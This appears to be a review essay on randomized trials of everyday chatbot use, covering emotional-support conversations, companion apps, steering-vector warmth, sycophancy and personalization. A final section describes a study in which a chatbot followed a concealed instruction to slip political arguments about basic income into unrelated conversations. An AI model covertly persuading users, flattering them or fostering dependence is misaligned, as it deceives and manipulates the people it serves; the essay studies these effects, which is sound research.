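A control group without ChatGPT would have been hard to add. About 47% of the participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and 35% used other assistants more often than that. If the control group had kept its usual habits, some members would still have been using chatbots, as happens when people in a chatbot holdout use a rival product. If the control group had been told to stop, the study would have measured the effect of giving up chatbots.

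### A shift in whom people want to talk to

Shi and colleagues analyzed a different outcome from the same trial. On the first and last days, participants had said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human, both or neither for each of seven activities, including casual conversation, help with a task, and "venting/talking about personal issues". Shi and colleagues focused on personal issues. Across the whole trial, the share who would choose a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

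Unlike those overall changes, the comparison between conversation types is randomized.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose a chatbot, first and last day | Would choose a human, first and last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Compared with the non-personal group, interest in confiding in a chatbot rose by 12.8 percentage points more in the personal group and 10.7 points more in the open-ended group. Willingness to confide in a human fell by 8.8 points more in the personal group, while the difference for the open-ended group was smaller and not statistically significant. People in both the personal and open-ended groups talked to ChatGPT daily because the study required it. The personal group received prompts by email each day, and the open-ended group chose their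 own topics.

The first-day figures in the table are a reason for caution, because 31.6% of the personal group already favoured a chatbot, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 327 people in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of 3 or 4 points, but this one is more than 11. The heavy exclusions may have left different kinds of people in the two groups, or some people may have already known which conversations they would have when they answered the first survey. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preference and still found that the personal group had about three times the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end. But if the groups differed in their initial interest in chatbots, they may also have differed in how readily that interest would grow.

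Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when the conversations turned personal. The open-ended group fits this conclusion less well than the other two. An automated classifier labelled 43.1% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, but only 9.6% in the open-ended group, yet the two groups' preferences for a chatbot shifted by similar amounts. A few emotional-support conversations may be enough to shift preferences. The non-personal prompts may also have taught people to see ChatGPT as a reference tool, and so held back a shift that ordinary use would have produced.

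The paper also links the shift to the content of the conversations. People whose chatbot had often validated their feelings were more likely to favour a chatbot at the end. But validation was not randomized, and someone already warming to the chatbot would probably tell it more and so receive more validation.

If the shift is real, the trial's original outcomes did not detect it. The assigned topics seem to have changed whom people would turn to, but Fang and colleagues found no detectable difference in loneliness or socializing. A stated preference may or may not lead to a change in behaviour, and Shi and colleagues did not track whom people actually confided in afterwards.

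### Choosing a partner and being given one

In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner, told them which it was, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final analysis covered 944 people.

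People who had chosen the AI and got it were the most satisfied, scoring 1.2 to 1.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who talked to a human. Those who had wanted a human and got the AI rated it only about half a point above the human partners for satisfaction, and no higher for empathy or enjoyment. Yet a separate AI model scored the chatbot as equally empathetic toward both groups. People seem to have judged similar replies differently depending on whether they had wanted to talk to an AI. However, the researchers randomized only the partner, not the preference, so people who chose the AI may simply have been more inclined to like it.

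This makes the results of any trial that assigns everyone to use a chatbot harder to interpret. The average result combines people who would have sought out such conversations with people who would have avoided them, but in daily life the first group has most of the conversations.

Before the conversation, about 68% of people in the AI group and about 62% of those in the human group preferred an AI. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Preference for AI rose by about 2 points after talking to one and fell by about 17 after talking to a human, though these changes are approximate because the two questions were worded differently. Shi and colleagues take the gap between the groups afterwards as evidence that using AI for support makes people more likely to return to it, but most of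 the gap seems to come from people warming to human strangers, whom they found much less judgmental than they had expected. A group that had no conversation would have shown how much each kind of conversation changed people's preferences.

### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a control group that didn't use a chatbot. At Princeton University, the researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing New York Times word games. The games also involved typing alone on a device for a daily reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of conversation better than an idle control group would. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had done the task, and 155 completed the study.

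The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a broad score for relationships and daily functioning), or in how much they thought the task had helped or harmed their relationships. But with about 78 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 SD or more, so it could have missed effects several times larger than those of giving up Facebook.

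The one difference was that Replika users scored about half a point higher, after one week and again after two, on a five-point scale of wanting company, support or someone to talk to. By the last day the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the rise as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions did not mention people, so someone who wanted to talk to Replika could have given the same answers.

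Their main claim is that Replika users who wanted more connection at the start reported a greater effect on their relationships partly because they saw the chatbot as more humanlike. Users who wanted more connection tended to see it as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported greater effects. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third, seeing the chatbot as humanlike accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting connection and the reported effect.

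The study's random assignment does not support this claim, because the researchers randomized neither people's desire for connection nor how humanlike they found the chatbot. Some people may give high ratings on all such questions. There is some sign of this in the word-game group, where people who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported a larger social impact. The estimated link was almost identical to the one among Replika users (0.31 and 0.30), although wanting connection predicted seeing a mind in Replika but not in the games. The impact measure was also people's own judgment of what the task had done to them, which is unreliable when effects go unnoticed. On the social health scale, which did not ask participants to name a cause, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike did not differ detectably from the rest.

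Four weeks after the study, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued using the app, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. This is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of using a companion chatbot will hook an average person. It is weak evidence about people who download Replika because they want a companion, since the study assigned it to these participants.

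### A few users with most of the emotional conversations

OpenAI also studied users who had not been assigned to a group. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. The analysis is observational, so it cannot show how those exchanges affected users, but it suggests that an average effect might miss this small group. If 1% of users changed by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by 0.01 SD. A trial of 981 ordinary adults would contain about ten such people, roughly one in each of its nine groups.

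## Warm and agreeable chatbots over three to four weeks

The MIT and OpenAI trial varied the mode and topic of conversation. Three later trials instead varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged friendship, how readily it agreed with people, and how much information it had about them. Each participant used only one version.

### Setting a dose of warmth

The obvious way to make a chatbot friendlier is to give it an instruction, but instructions have drawbacks in an experiment. "Be quite friendly" is not a measured amount, and participants can undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces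 a word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more eager to form a relationship, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

To find the vector, the researchers generated about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking answers used humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure. The researchers then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking answers more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B because the method requires access to a model's internal workings.

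In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations with the chatbot at different steering strengths (λ). Their ratings of how relationship-seeking it was rose linearly with λ, while its coherence barely changed. The steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only received instructions.

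As the dose increased, the model became more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but people with warmer versions probably still got more agreement. The trials cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

### What four weeks of warmth changed

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not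 randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

The table compares the two warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1), averaged over the main trial. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold | Change during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
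| Helpful | +0.2 | Gap stayed about the same |
| Sad that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Gap stayed about the same |

The engagement gap shrank because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People may have tired of warmth, but that would explain only about half of the change. From the first session to the twentieth, the warm versions lost about 3.2 points and the cold ones gained about 3.6. A company that compared the versions after one session would have overestimated the warm versions' advantage at week four almost threefold.

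These differences are probably larger than those between two ordinary products, because the comparison leaves out the unsteered model and includes versions that the researchers deliberately made cold. Kirk and colleagues also measured 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28. Relationship-seeking had been rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

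Engagement, attachment and interest in AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, the warmest setting, where the chatbot's displays of emotion may have put people off. The trial could detect this peak because it used a steering vector to set several levels of warmth. An experiment with only a cold version and a very warm one would have missed it. But with only five levels, the trial shows only that the peak lies somewhere between the unsteered model and the warmest one.

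The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the others (65.6 against 35.9). Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version but also common with the coldest, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. In a non-randomized comparison, the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity about the chatbot's reply.

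Warmth had no detectable effect on psychological health. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The emotional health result rules out a difference as large as the 0.060 SD that people gained by giving up Facebook. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed policy. The personal conversations may have done harm, or the policy debates may have done good. The single-session study suggests the second explanation, but only through the weaker, non-randomized comparison.

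Everyone used a chatbot daily, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so these results concern the value of extra warmth, not of having a chatbot. Studies with other comparison groups have found benefits from using chatbots. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion ended with better well-being than students without one. It also describes experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube did. In another study, texting a randomly chosen student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

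A month of use did change what people believed about AI in general. Those who used warm versions rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on whether they really are conscious and have feelings. A single session had no detectable effect on belief in actual consciousness and feelings a month later. Few people would treat a chatbot's tone as evidence about the nature of AI, so this effect plausibly went unnoticed, but the researchers do not report asking people what had shaped their beliefs.

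### Liking, wanting and fading novelty

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that people usually want things about as much as they like them, but the two can differ. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe experiments on rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats no longer sought food, but their faces still showed normal pleasure when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more reactive in vulnerable people, whether or not they still like the drug.

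Wanting can also go unnoticed. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They called both worthless and often insisted that they had pressed the two buttons equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. If chatbots could produce this kind of wanting, a survey would miss it.

Kirk and colleagues argue that a similar but milder separation of wanting from liking began in their trial, as people liked the warm versions less over time but became more attached to them. A simpler explanation is that the novelty wore off. Both explanations predict falling engagement, so the argument for separation depends on the evidence that wanting grew.

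That evidence is mostly the sadness rating, which rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose faster at higher doses, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The average warm and cold doses are 1.5 units apart, so the gap between them widened by about 0.9 points a week. This result only just passed the significance threshold, and the rise came mainly in the last week. People rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks, the conversations stopped only until Monday, but in the fourth, people lost the chatbot for good, along with a paid daily task. The rise may therefore reflect this change in their situation more than a growing desire. The faster rise with warm versions would then mean that those people had more to lose, which is evidence of attachment but not of wanting that grew while liking fell.

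Sadness at an ending is also an odd measure of wanting. Robinson and Berridge distinguish wanting from the distress of withdrawal, partly because people relapse long after that distress has passed. Kirk and colleagues' reliance measure is closer to wanting because it included wishing to talk to the AI between sessions. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with warm versions, but the measure also included whether people had used the chatbot's information or advice.

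The results across levels of warmth fit the ordinary pattern, in which people want what they like. People found the moderately warm version the most engaging and were most attached to it. They liked the warmest version less and were also less attached to it. If they had wanted it more despite liking it less, that would have been clearer evidence that wanting had separated from liking.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and sadness rose or fell. Liking fell and sadness rose in 23% of people, which the researchers call "signals of dependency formation", while both rose in 45%. They estimate that one more person fitted the dependency profile for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. Most people who fitted the profile would therefore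 probably have fitted it with a cold chatbot as well. The sorting also ignores the size of each change, so a half-point drop in liking counts the same as a much larger one. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one, at one additional person in 11.

The trial clearly shows that novelty faded, but the separation of liking and wanting remains a hypothesis. The best evidence of increased demand is that people with warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. But they still found their chatbot more engaging than the other group did, so their interest may come from liking it. According to *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, researchers often measure wanting by how much effort people will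 make to get something. A stronger test would offer participants unpaid access after the trial, record who came back and how often, and ask whether they still enjoyed it.

### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with its user. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of agreement separately from warmth. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most damage there.

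All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update OpenAI withdrew. The sycophantic one was told to support the user's views. The neutral one took no side, and a second pass through a language model removed any validating language, which matters because models tend to flatter without being told to. This second pass may also have made the neutral chatbot seem less caring than a tactful, impartial friend would be, although the tone instructions were the same.

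At the end of each week, people rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. They still favoured people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (0.19 SD). The sycophantic chatbot's users also rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD). That difference is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

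The satisfaction result needs replication. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure and made no prediction about it. Of their four main outcomes, preference for AI advice differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups, but feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and the tendency to rate oneself above the average person did not. With about 340 people per group, the simple formula gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of about 0.21 SD, though repeated weekly answers make the estimates more precise. Statistically significant estimates tend to be too large when the true effect is near or below that limit.

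The researchers suggest that the chatbot made human company seem worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by humans than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. But the gap partly measures how well people feel understood by others, which likely tracks social satisfaction whatever a chatbot does. Someone who had quarrelled with a partner that week would probably report both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction.

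A separate experiment with 592 people also supports the explanation. After one conversation about a personal problem, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). The researchers measured these expectations but did not observe later conversations with friends, relatives or partners.

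### What the group without a chatbot can show

Ibrahim and colleagues report the satisfaction result relative to the neutral chatbot, not to having no chatbot, so two different explanations fit it. Sycophancy may have lowered satisfaction from 5.70 to 5.51, or three weeks of impartial advice may have improved people's relationships while the flattering advice had no effect. In the second case, sycophantic chatbots would deprive people of a benefit without making them worse off than before.

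Comparison with the group without a chatbot could in principle show which of these accounts is right, but that group took only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly ratings to compare. Its members also did not spend 12 sessions thinking about their relationships, and doing so might change how satisfied people feel even without AI. The results therefore firmly support the title's claim, that sycophantic AI makes human interaction less satisfying, only as a comparison between kinds of chatbot.

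In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions, an ordinary chatbot drew people with opposite leanings together. Extra sycophancy undid most of that effect but didn't leave them further apart than no chat did, so it did harm only by removing a benefit. Part of that benefit was accuracy, as the ordinary chatbot improved people's answers by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer.

The best-known single-session result has the same problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in 2026, reports that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they were right. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison chatbot was anti-sycophantic, so some of the difference may have come from that chatbot challenging its users. Ibrahim and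 colleagues used a neutral comparison with 1,099 people and found no detectable increase in blame of the other person or decrease in perspective-taking after a sycophantic conversation.

### Whether people notice flattery and want it

Participants in the Science study rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, according to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*. The ratings support the conclusion that people did not regard the agreement as bias, but not the article's broader conclusion that they could not tell which type of chatbot they had been talking to. In the three-week trial, participants' ratings at the end confirmed that they noticed when a chatbot validated them. A person can see that a chatbot is agreeable, take this as a sign that their position is sound, and not notice that it has influenced them.

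People also tend to choose chatbots that agree with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles, without labels and in random order, and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

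This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. But Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with ones that offered no validation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount of flattery with a great deal. Together, the results suggest that people want some validation but not an unlimited amount, much as Kirk and colleagues' participants preferred moderate warmth. Participants in the choice experiment also had only three exchanges with each style, and Kirk and colleagues found that warmth appealed most at first impression.

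In Conlon and Schwardmann's theoretical model, users who know roughly how much a chatbot flatters can discount its praise and still learn from what it tells them. Flattery distorts their decisions only when it exceeds what they are used to. Consistent with this, AI advice moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. If the model is right, a given level of sycophancy should affect users less as they gain experience.

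Participants in the three-week trial showed little sign of such learning. The shift toward seeking advice from the sycophantic chatbot appeared early and persisted, and participants came to feel more understood by it, even though it forgot every conversation. The results may differ partly because the trial measured feelings and preferences, while the single-session experiment measured decisions. Knowing that a chatbot gives praise easily can correct a person's judgment about an investment without making the praise less pleasant. The effect on advice-seeking did not clearly grow during the trial, so an argument for long-term harm cannot assume that it would keep growing.

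### Personalization and mere repetition

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a chatbot has more influence when it has information about its user. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. One received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and the third had only the current conversation. The analysis covers 992 people who talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days.

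Personalization made little difference to most outcomes. After the fifth day, people with personalized chatbots felt no closer to them than other participants did to theirs, and accepted no more of their impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Over the week, feelings of closeness rose by 0.15 points a day, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the last, while the average differences between groups were under 0.1. Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory had mostly null effects. In their study, people rated warm chatbots without memory as more personalized than cold ones, so warmth can apparently make people feel known.

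Personalization had some effects, but they are hard to interpret. On the first day, people with the two personalized chatbots were less willing to take their chatbot's advice, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. But the chatbot that used earlier conversations had none to use yet. It differed in its instructions on how to personalize, so the wording of those instructions probably produced at least some of the effect.

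The number of personal details in people's messages rose by about 0.25 per day with the chatbot that remembered them, compared with 0.16 in the unpersonalized group. Both groups gave similar ratings of how deep and intimate their conversations were, so people may have been disclosing more without realizing it. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the groups' average counts did not differ significantly after correction. Sharing several small facts also does not necessarily make a conversation more intimate.

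Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes common to all groups to repeated exposure, but no group answered the same daily questions without using a chatbot. The topics also changed each day, so if everyone discussed them in the same order, a more personal topic on day five would look like growing closeness. Answering a question repeatedly can also change the answers. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes "initial elevation", in which people's first reports are higher than later ones for no apparent reason, and notes that repetition may change how people understand a question. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found unexplained differences between answers given on the first day and a week later. However, *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* looked for initial elevation and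 found none.

A control group removes these errors only if researchers survey it as often as the treatment group. Suppose that people rate their loneliness from 0 to 100:

| Hypothetical group | First day | Last day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, daily survey | 50 | 42 | −8 |
| No chatbot, daily survey | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| No chatbot, survey on first and last day only | 50 | 48 | −2 |

The chatbot's effect is the difference between the first two groups, a fall of 2 points. If the researchers had only the last group as a control, they would report a fall of 6 points and attribute the effect of answering surveys to the chatbot. The group without a chatbot in the three-week sycophancy trial and the people with a single session in Kirk and colleagues' research both resemble this last group.

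Initial elevation would lower ratings over time, so it cannot explain why closeness rose in the DeepMind trial. It could contribute to the fall in feeling understood that Kirk and colleagues saw at every dose. It is less likely to explain differences between randomized versions of a chatbot, because people using each version answered the same questions equally often.

After five days, people with the unpersonalized and remembering chatbots were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start. This too is a before-and-after change with no chatbot-free group for comparison. In the narrower randomized comparison, people whose chatbot used the survey profile ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalized group.

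### Pay, self-report and the length of the trials

All three trials paid people to talk to a chatbot. Few participants left, with 91% of those who began Kirk and colleagues' trial reaching the final session and 84% of chatbot users in the sycophancy trial completing all 12. This protects the randomized comparison much better than in the MIT and OpenAI trial, where exclusions weakened it. But payment also prevents researchers from seeing who would have lost interest and who would have come back unpaid, which is the behaviour that matters for claims about dependence. Payment cannot readily explain a difference between versions, since everyone in a trial earned the same rate, but it may have made that difference smaller by keeping bored users talking.

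Most of the outcomes are self-reported ratings, which can be skewed by differences in how people use a scale, even in a randomized comparison. Three weeks of affirmation might raise a person's standard for a "satisfying" conversation, so that they rate the same evening with friends lower even though they enjoyed it just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others, which is consistent with either a real loss of enjoyment or a stricter standard. Ratings from the friends would help distinguish these two explanations.

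The effect sizes are also hard to compare across the trials. Kirk and colleagues report most effects in points on a 100-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues convert theirs to standard deviations using only the variation that their statistical model leaves unexplained. This is smaller than the full spread among people, so it makes effects look larger. Their 0.19 SD for a day's increase in closeness is therefore not equivalent to the 0.19 SD difference in advice-seeking after weeks of sycophancy.

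Finally, a month is short compared with the years people may spend using a chatbot. If the engagement gap in Kirk and colleagues' trial had kept closing at 0.36 points per session, it would have vanished after about 11 more sessions, and the cold versions would then have become more engaging. If the gap had levelled off, as Google searchers' behaviour did when they learned to ignore ads, the warm versions would have kept a small lead indefinitely. The trial ended too early to show which would happen, which matters to a company deciding how friendly to make its chatbot.

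## Eight weeks of hidden political argument

Researchers who study political persuasion by AI usually assign people a conversation about politics. In the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the minds of British adults on 707 political issues. The study had 76,977 participants. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

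That figure applies to people who are already discussing politics with a chatbot. It doesn't show how often such a discussion would start in ordinary use, or how a brief political remark would affect people during a conversation about something else. Velez and colleagues designed their basic-income experiment to find out by hiding the persuasion in eight weeks of everyday chatbot use.

### A chatbot with a confidential goal

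In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and enrolled 4,423 of them on a chatbot platform built for the study. The platform had the usual features of a commercial assistant, including web search, voice and memory of the user's preferences. People could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5, but most stayed with DeepSeek.

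The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups after about four weeks of use. For 1,422 people, they added a hidden instruction to the chatbot about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Because the last two groups had the same chatbot until that survey, the researchers pooled them as the control group for hidden persuasion.

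The instruction, headed "Private confidential goals", told the model to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare policy, and then to add one or two sentences on basic income "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". The model was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if it fitted. It argued against basic income with the 855 people who supported the policy and for it with the 468 who opposed it. The researchers chose a side at random for the 99 who were neutral.

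Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations and $10 for the final survey. About 81% of each group answered that survey, so differences in who dropped out are unlikely to have biased the comparison. The sample was more Democratic than the states' voters (51.5% compared with 39.3%) and more likely to vote.

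### How often the argument reached people

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because everyday conversations lead to it. On their platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems and another 4.5% concerned everyday money and work, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Still, the hidden argument reached people much less often than it would have in a survey experiment. The researchers measured its reach in several ways that are easy to confuse.

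| What the measure counts | Result in the hidden-persuasion group |
|---|---|
| Conversations in which the chatbot raised basic income | about 3.4% |
| People who met any mention of it | about 60% |
| People who met an argument for the assigned side | 44% |
| The same, among people who answered the final survey, minus the share in the control group | 51 percentage points |

The percentage of conversations is far lower than the percentages of people because each person had many conversations. Participants held 202,521 during the treatment period, or about 64 each, so a rate of 3.4% means the chatbot mentioned the policy in roughly two conversations per person. On average, it argued for the assigned side in only 1.2 of those conversations. In the rest of them, it mentioned the policy without clearly taking that side.

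The 51-point figure is higher than 44% because it leaves out people who skipped the final survey. If about 52% of the 1,154 who answered had encountered an argument, then only about one in eight of the rest had. Presumably many of those who didn't answer had stopped using the platform. The researchers have to use the 51-point figure to calculate the complier effect, because they measured opinions only in people who answered.

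These numbers are also higher than the instruction would produce in ordinary use. Nearly five weeks into the treatment, the researchers added a lead story to the daily digest, and a week later they added conversation starters. All groups received both, but the researchers had chosen them to create openings to bring up basic income. Exposure had built up slowly until then and nearly doubled afterwards.

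The two sides of the argument did not reach people equally. With an early draft of the instruction, the model raised basic income in 8 of 40 test conversations when told to support it and in 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. The researchers rewrote the instruction with an automated tool until the rates in testing were much closer, at 30% and 23%. But in the first week of live use, 29% of people assigned arguments in favour encountered the topic, compared with 16% of those assigned arguments against, although the two instructions differed only in the words that told the model which side to take.

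### The size of the effect

After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 SD toward the assigned side. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD compared with a placebo chat. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a 1-to-5 scale, or about 12% of its range, which is about what earlier survey experiments would suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average shift of 9.4% of their scale, or 15.2% among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. The voters in the basic-income trial were therefore not unusually hard to persuade, but the hidden arguments moved them by only about 1% of the scale.

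The evidence that the hidden arguments had any effect is modest. Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which checks only whether opinions moved toward the assigned side. An estimate is statistically significant on this test if it is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, rather than the usual 1.96. With a standard error of 0.018, this lowers the threshold from about 0.035 SD to 0.030, and the estimate of 0.034 is between the two. The one-sided p-value is 0.025, while the ordinary 95% interval runs from zero to 0.069.

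A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers chose it before they had any results and had a clear reason to expect an effect in one direction. But the trial could easily have missed an effect this small, so the estimate may well be too large. If the true effect were 0.015 SD, any significant estimate would be at least twice that size.

The trial gives much stronger evidence against a large effect, because even the top of the interval, 0.069 SD, is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

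### Why rarity alone does not explain the gap

An obvious explanation is that half of the hidden-persuasion group never met an argument. If those who did had moved as far as people in the open conversation, the average effect across the group would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD

This is more than five times the effect the researchers found. The complier effect was only about 0.07 SD, so the tenfold gap has two parts:

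0.36/0.034 ≈ (1/0.51) × (0.36/0.067) ≈ 2 × 5

Rare exposure accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on people who did encounter the argument accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention is a much weaker treatment than a sustained discussion. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But people who encountered the argument did so in about 2.7 conversations on average, which would total roughly 150 words, or about 70% as many as in the open conversation. The effect was only about a fifth as large. This comparison is crude, because it multiplies a median by an average and leaves out sentences that made the case without naming the policy. Still, it suggests that the setting mattered as well as the amount, since someone asking for help with a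 budget can skip a sentence about government policy, while someone assigned to discuss that policy has to read the argument and reply.

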